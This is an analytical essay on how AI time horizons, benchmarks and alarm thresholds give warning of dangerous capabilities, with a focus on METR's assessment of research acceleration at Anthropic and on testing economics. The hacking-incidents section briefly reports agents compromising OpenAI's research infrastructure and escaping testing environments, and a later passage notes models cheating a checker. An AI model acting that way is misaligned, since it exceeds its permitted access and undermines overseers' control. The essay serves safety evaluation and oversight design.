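Forecasts based on human time also assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. This is true on average for METR's software tasks, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* cites two studies in which it largely wasn't. In METR's study of other domains, Kwa and Cheng (2025) found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and questioned whether a time horizon was a sound measure there. Mertens and colleagues (2026) found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

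When task length is only weakly related to success, a small improvement can look very large. Suppose a model's success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 45% to 55%, a gain of 0.4 in log-odds. If each doubling of the time a task takes humans lowers the log-odds by 0.6, which is typical of METR's results, the model's horizon grows 1.6-fold. If each doubling lowers them by only 0.1, the same gain makes the horizon grow 16-fold, though the model completes only ten more tasks in every hundred.

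METR's cross-domain study, which found similar exponential growth in several fields, does not contradict this. Horizons can rise steadily from year to year even in a field where task length is a poor predictor of which tasks a model will fail. In such a field, a developer could use the trend to compare models but not to predict whether a model can do a particular month-long project. Nguyen and Fithian add in their reanalysis that a single scale of difficulty can still be useful where human time predicts difficulty poorly.

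They also ask whether the tasks are representative of real ones, so that solving them shows the capability people have in mind. They assume that METR's tasks are, but their statistics cannot test this assumption.

### From agents' successes to faster research

Even success on real tasks does not automatically speed up research. By October, OpenAI's agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, after an elevenfold increase, according to The Rundown AI. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points to charts in OpenAI's November post showing token use rising about tenfold from July while experiments per researcher nearly level off.

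METR found a clearer effect at Anthropic. It measured the company's progress on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's data are evidence against this explanation, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should have a similar effect.

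Neither finding is decisive. METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also measured research output by benchmark scores, so if benchmark gains exaggerate practical progress, the estimate of 1.9 exaggerates it too. At OpenAI, a shortage of computing power could keep the number of experiments flat no matter how good the agents are, and OpenAI listed computing power among the limits on progress in its September post.

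That post also explains why agents could have a modest effect at first and a large one later. As they take over more of the work, the tasks they cannot do take up a growing share of researchers' time and hold back everything else. If agents do a fraction f of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With s = 10, the factor is 1.8 when agents do 50% of the work, 5.3 when they do 90% and 9.2 when they do 99%. A developer who saw little acceleration at 50% could be badly wrong to expect only slightly more at 90%.

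Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Even if this work had taken no time, the formula would give a speedup of only 1.35. To reach 1.9, Claude would also have had to help substantially with the remaining work, or lead a much larger share by October.

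The remaining work includes choosing what to study. High-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote up to August, and the company's researchers still criticise the agents' judgement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents' poor performance on open-ended research as an unresolved bottleneck, although AI may not have to get past it to improve itself. Models also do worse on METR's judgement tasks than on programming, which suggests that time horizons measured on checkable work overstate how close AI is to running a research programme.

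### A trial in biology

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview on a benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, and in a trial where biologists worked with the models' help. Mythos Preview did better in both. Its odds of a right answer on the benchmark were 1.4 times those of Opus 4.6, and biologists' odds of avoiding a critical error were 1.8 times as high with its help. The groups in the trial were too small to show whether the models' practical help grew faster than their scores.

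On the benchmark, both models scored far above the level that Anthropic treats as notable, but in the trial even the people who used Mythos Preview fell well short of the notable level. The models therefore looked closer to dangerous on the benchmark than in the trial, and in this case the benchmark overstated their practical ability.

The trial is closer to real harm than a set of questions, but its participants only wrote instructions. Carrying them out in a laboratory could expose further mistakes, or let people notice and correct the ones in their instructions.

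### Incidents in hacking

In hacking, OpenAI had to deal with a real intrusion before it had reason to think that a model had reached "critical", its highest danger level. On 20 July 2026, it temporarily shut down a service that it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It reports having preliminary evidence on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities, and it then imposed further restrictions on that model.

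This compares dates rather than scores. OpenAI's post does not name the models behind the July intrusion or give their benchmark results, so we can't rule out that a test showed the ability earlier. The agents may also have got in because security was weak, in which case models well below the critical level could have done the same.

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both got full marks on Cybench, but in Anthropic's Firefox tests only Mythos Preview could regularly turn flaws into working attacks. Someone who used Cybench to judge the risk of attacks on browsers would have overestimated the danger from Opus 4.6 and missed how much more capable Mythos Preview was.

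Incidents are an awkward measure because they depend on how much people use the models as well as on what the models can do. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments. If the risk per hour of agent work is constant, eleven times as many hours will bring eleven times as many incidents with no change in ability. Danger in the world can therefore grow while every capability score stays the same, and it can fall when a developer improves its monitoring or restricts access to a model.

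### False alarms and missing alarms

A scale that overstates practical ability gives false alarms. The developer adds safeguards too early, and after a few false alarms its staff may stop taking alarms seriously. But if a model is unusually strong at one dangerous skill that the scale hardly reflects, the scale gives no alarm.

Correcting for false alarms can make real alarms come too late. Suppose a developer accepts Naam's ratio and divides every benchmark horizon by 33. That is about five doublings, so at 3.6 to 4.3 months per doubling, its alarms will come 18 to 22 months later. This delay may be right for research assistance. But if models hack real systems about as well as they hack test systems, the developer will learn of a dangerous hacking ability a year and a half too late.

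Models have strong and weak points even within METR's software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated runs of each AI model on each task. In 83% of cases, every run had the same result, but if the runs were independent, this would happen in only about 60%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may therefore still complete some ten- or twenty-hour tasks nearly every time. If one of those tasks is dangerous, the average won't reveal that the model can do it.

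A developer is also more likely to discover a false alarm than a missed danger. After an alarm, it can run a trial and find that the model is less capable than the benchmark suggested, as Anthropic did in virology. When nothing looks unusual, nobody has a reason to run a trial. Occasional trials in fields with harmless-looking scores would help correct this.

### What would settle it

To find out how much of Naam's ratio is real, OpenAI could draw a random sample of the tasks its researchers delegate. One person who knows the project and one who does not would each try the task and record how long it took. Agents would attempt it several times without help, and automatic tests and human reviewers would mark the results. The number of tasks that the people also failed would indicate roughly how many requests are impossible. With 200 tasks, the standard error of a 46% success rate would be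 about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to tell whether familiarity with the project, impossible requests or stricter marking explains most of the gap.

Measuring how agents affect research speed would require an experiment that randomly assigned which projects could use them. In a survey for OpenAI's November post, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep using agents. That is a strong opinion, but the choice was hypothetical, and people can misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

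For biology, the most useful evidence would come from repeating the same trial with five or six successive models and a control group without AI. Two models can show that scores and practical help rose together once, but not how much help a given score implies. For hacking, developers could publish the number of serious incidents per thousand hours of agent work for each model, next to the scores it received before those incidents. They would need to define a serious incident in advance and say how closely they monitored the agents, since closer monitoring finds more incidents.

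Developers already have much of this information. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development, and Naam wants Anthropic in particular to release data as detailed as OpenAI's.

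## How much warning does each measure give, and at what cost in false alarms?

A developer that needs a year to build safeguards wants a measure that gives a year's notice, and has to accept that it will sometimes prepare for a danger that never comes. The amount of notice depends on the developer's tests, where it sets the alarm threshold, how fast models improve and how long testing takes.

### A theory of late detection

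Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place every dangerous capability on a single line. The most dangerous current AI model is at level y_t, which tends to rise over time. Tests for levels above y_t always fail. Tests for lower levels may detect the danger or miss it, and a function r(u) gives the rate of detection at each level u. Evaluators report ŷ, the highest level at which any test detected danger. The chance that ŷ is no higher than some level y is

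F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from y to y_t

If the threshold is y*, the chance that the tests have revealed a crossing is 1 − F(y*). With the same rate k at every level, this becomes

1 − exp(−k(y_t − y*))

The estimate ŷ then trails the true level by about 1/k on average. Bova and colleagues call this gap the bias.

In the paper's example, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI models advance by one unit per time step. With the more sensitive tests, evaluators discover that models have crossed the threshold half a step late on average. With the less sensitive tests, they discover it 1.5 steps late on average, and there is a just under 10% chance that they never do. Detection rates of 2 per unit for the more sensitive tests and 0.5 for the less sensitive ones reproduce these figures.

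If funding runs out and the rate drops to 0.1 for all levels above 6, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to about 10% for the better tests and 40% for the weaker ones. The average lag with the weaker tests falls to 1.27 steps, because it covers only the crossings that evaluators discover, and they now miss most of those they would have discovered late.

Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed testing budget between tests near the current frontier and tests at and beyond the threshold. A developer who pays only for tests near the frontier falls further behind as models advance. If it pays only for the harder tests, it sees no approach towards the threshold and may cut its testing budget because nothing seems to be happening. Bova and colleagues also find that a developer who starts late must spend more in less time for even a moderate chance of detection. Competition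 makes this worse, because early funding keeps the estimates accurate for a while, which gives false confidence before the tests run out.

In this theory, evaluators can only discover a crossing after it has happened. For advance warning, they need an alarm set some distance m below the threshold. The chance that it has gone off by the time models reach the threshold is 1 − e^(−km). For an alarm one unit below, that is 86% with the sensitive tests and 39% with the weak ones. Setting the alarm lower can make up for weak tests, which also reach 86% when the alarm is four units below the threshold.

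Two assumptions in Bova and colleagues' theory make the most sensitive tests look better than they are. The first is that a test never indicates a danger that is absent, so the extra warning brings no false alarms. The second is that a model never passes a test above its level, which rules out the rare early successes that repeated sampling is meant to find. Bova and colleagues did not fit the theory to real evaluations because detection rates are hard to infer from published results.

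### Five instruments, one series of models

The first section's example of 50 equally hard tasks can be used to compare the measures on both warning time and false alarms. Eight models appear four months apart. Each model's log-odds of solving a task are one unit higher than the previous model's, and the eighth model reaches the 50% threshold. If the first appears in January 2027, the eighth appears in May 2029.

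Each instrument below has an alarm level that a model no better than the first one would reach at most 5% of the time. The dates show when the chance that the alarm has gone off passes 50% and when it reaches 95%. Lead times are in brackets.

| Instrument | Alarm level | Chance of false alarm | More likely than not | At least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass-or-fail run per task | 1 success | 4% | Jan 2028 (16 months) | May 2028 (12 months) |
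| 100 runs per task | 9 successes in 5,000 | 4% | May 2027 (24 months) | Sept 2027 (20 months) |
| Step counts, one run per task | average of 4.9 steps | 4% | Sept 2027 (20 months) | Jan 2028 (16 months) |
| 50 easier tasks on the same IRT scale | 6 successes | 3% | May 2027 (24 months) | Sept 2027 (20 months) |
| Trend on the easier tasks | third model solves 4 more than the first | 5% | Sept 2027 (20 months) | Sept 2027 (20 months) |

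The calculation assumes that runs are independent, marking is perfect and results arrive immediately. For the step counts, it also assumes that every task has 30 steps in sequence, with the same chance of success at each. The easier tasks are assumed to be exactly four units easier and to draw on the same ability. Finally, the developer is assumed to know the first model's true success rate when setting the alarms, which is optimistic for a new test.

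The easier tasks give as much warning as running each of the harder tasks 100 times, with a hundredth as many runs. At $85 a run, the UK AI Security Institute's figure for Opus 4.5 on its cyber range, testing a model costs $4,250 instead of $425,000. But someone has to write the easier tasks and establish how much easier they are. If they are three units easier, not the four the developer assumed, models will reach the threshold four months sooner after the alarm than the developer expects.

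Repeated runs also make the alarm very sensitive to marking errors. If the checker wrongly passes one attempt in 500, perhaps because the model has found a way to cheat, 5,000 runs will include about ten false successes. That is enough to set off the alarm nearly every time, even for a model no better than the first. With one run per task, the same error rate raises the chance of a false alarm only to about 14%. Repeated runs also help less if models tend to pass or fail a given task every time, as GPT-5 did on many of METR's tasks. The extra 99 runs per task then add little information, and most of the eight-month advantage disappears.

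Counting completed steps gives four months more warning than pass-or-fail marking, with almost no extra false alarms. The gain would be smaller if one hard step stopped most runs, as probably happened on the cyber range.

The trend gives no earlier warning than a simple alarm on the same easier tasks, but it also estimates when the threshold will be reached. In September 2027 the best estimate would be that the threshold is 20 months away, which is correct. Changing the slope by one standard error either way gives a range of 14 to 31 months. The forecast also assumes that progress continues at a steady pace. If progress doubled in speed after the third model, only ten months would remain.

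### What a lower alarm level costs

A developer can also get more warning from the original test by lowering the score that triggers the alarm. The next table shows the results with one run per task. The last two columns cover two model families that never reach the threshold, so every alarm in them is false. One family stays at the first model's level for all eight releases, while the other improves to the fourth model's level and then stops.

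| Alarm level | Likely lead time if progress continues | False alarm, no improvement | False alarm, progress stops at the fourth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 50 | 16 months | 31% | 99% |
| 2 successes | 12 months | under 1% | 74% |
| 5 successes | 8 months | almost 0% | 1% |

The 31% is due to chance, and further testing can remove most of it. If the developer responds to a single success by running each task 100 times, and acts only on nine or more successes, the figure falls below 2%. This reduces lead time only by the time the extra runs take.

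Further testing does not help with the other family. Its fourth model really does succeed 1.8% of the time, and no test of that model can show whether the next one will be better. A developer who wants 12 months' notice must therefore act on some families that will stall, and perhaps many. If the developer thinks stalling is as likely as continued progress, lowering the alarm threshold from five successes to two makes sense when the benefit of four more months of preparation is greater than about three quarters of the harm from a needless alarm.

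The cost of a false alarm depends on the response to it. Building safeguards early wastes some money if the danger never comes, but withholding a useful model for a year costs far more. Developers can therefore set two alarm levels, a low one that triggers more tests and preparation and a high one that triggers restrictions.

### Delays in testing

The runs for a time-horizon evaluation should take about a day, according to METR, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first have to set up access and find suitable agent software, and then infrastructure breaks or tasks need repairs.

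Two weeks matter little by themselves, because the horizon grows by only about 9% in that time at the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports from METR's November update. The delay before a test starts, or before anyone publishes the result, can be much longer. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and METR added an early version of the model to its page on 8 May, 73 days later. At the same rate, horizons grow by about 60% in that time. METR publishes results only for public models, leaves some of those unmeasured, and warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models.

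A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January update, had already estimated tenfold annual growth, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but the pace had not slowed by November.

At that pace, a developer who wants a year's notice must set its alarm at a tenth of the threshold. For tasks that take a working month, the target Kwa and colleagues chose, that is about 17 hours. METR considered its January tasks unreliable above 16 hours, so the scale began to fail at about the length where the alarm would need to go off.

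Developers' testing schedules add to the delay. In 2024, Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. At the recent pace, horizons grow 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but any alarm level chosen for the three-month interval should have been lowered to account for the extra growth.

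### A forecast overtaken in seven weeks

In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The best horizon was then about five hours, so the forecast implied 2.3 doublings during the year. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, an increase of 1.3 doublings. Seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra called the forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative".

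Cotra also used evidence besides the uncertain 12-hour figure. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Agents had also written a browser and a C compiler to very precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours on tasks like METR's.

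That guess may prove too high. At the recent pace, the working week that Faisal reported for GPT-6 Astra in November would grow to only about 50 hours by the end of December, although METR's change of tasks makes this comparison rough. Still, a developer who had followed the January forecast would have prepared too slowly. One who followed the March forecast would probably have prepared a few months early, which is a much less serious error.

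Cotra also doubts that the time a human needs will remain a good measure of difficulty for tasks this long. A team can usually divide a month-long software project into shorter pieces, so an agent that reliably handles two-week tasks might complete far longer projects with the help of other agents. In that case, a developer that set its alarm by the length of the whole project would expect the ability later than it arrives. One of Cotra's colleagues suggests measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, rather than one person.

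### An index reading at Anthropic

In its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR used a capability index as part of a judgement about risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment from Anthropic.

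METR measured a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's index by comparing the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Other reasonable analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

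Readers cannot check much of this. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR lists the kinds of evidence it could not discuss and adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public index figures alone show some acceleration, but they are too uncertain to establish a doubling.

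The date of the data mattered as much as the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Including internal models that Anthropic had not released makes that explanation untenable and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR dated these models by the day most employees got access to them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR did not ask to try the models itself.

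Anthropic's risk threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress, so the difference between a speedup of 1.9 and one of 2 matters in practice. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the company had exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

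METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. The time horizon doubles in about that time, so a warning this late is of little use to outsiders.

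In a May review of the February Risk Report, METR (2026) had already found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic's staff survey was small and coarse, and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. In August, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk at "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) interprets that rating as less confident than before, because the best task-based tests had saturated.

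An alarm set at a speedup of 1.5 would have given somewhat more warning. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came six weeks before METR's assessment, put the speedup at 1.5 or more. But a low threshold for a rate is likely to produce many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method for detecting a doubled pace wrongly reported a doubling 38% of the time.

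A developer who watches only an index can also overlook a large gain in a skill that matters. The August report describes an internal system, "Model 2", that was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, contrasts this with a big jump on a test of whether models could substitute for the company's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic had not trained the model in a broad range of skills, which would lower its index score.

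### What current thresholds measure

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July describes four danger thresholds in words, without specifying a time horizon, a particular index or a partial score. One threshold, for example, is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The company says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

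The threshold for automated research comes closest to using an index. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in aggregate capabilities and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

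The policy defines a doubled rate as two years of normal progress in one. If effective scale normally grows ninefold each year, a doubled rate means it grows 81-fold. This doubling is measured on a logarithmic scale, so the threshold requires equal units of capability, which Lewis and other sceptics say capability scales lack. Progress measured with a different index could cross the threshold on a different date.

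METR's estimate of 1.9 puts Anthropic just short of the threshold of 2. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

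A threshold based on researchers' productivity would have given more warning. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling progress, not productivity, and Cotra estimates that doubling progress takes much more than doubling productivity. Progress comes from both better methods and larger training runs. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so Cotra puts the current speedup in labour at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

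Researchers' productivity would therefore double long before the company's progress did. But productivity is hard to measure. When Anthropic asked its staff how much Opus 4.6 helped them, the answers ranged from 30% to 700%, so whether an alarm set at 100% went off could have depended on whom the company asked. The policy suggests that thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible.

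Anthropic's older policies relied more on measured quantities. In 2024 the company used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as a benchmark for autonomy. Its safety buffer was a sixfold increase in scale, but it admitted that it could not confidently predict, with its techniques, what capabilities a model would gain from such an increase. It used observation and rough predictions instead, and judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly.

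OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels also describe abilities in words. The frameworks of xAI and Magic use benchmark scores instead. These give a clear alarm, but its reliability depends on the benchmark. The alarm will be false if models can reach the score without the dangerous ability, and late if the benchmark is harder than the dangerous task.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a legal rule that requires no capability test. It would cover developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Developers know roughly how much computing power a model will take before they train it, so a compute threshold gives the most warning of any measure and has no floor or ceiling effect. But it also covers many models that turn out to be harmless. Anthropic expects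 that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a fixed limit would start to miss them, and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later.
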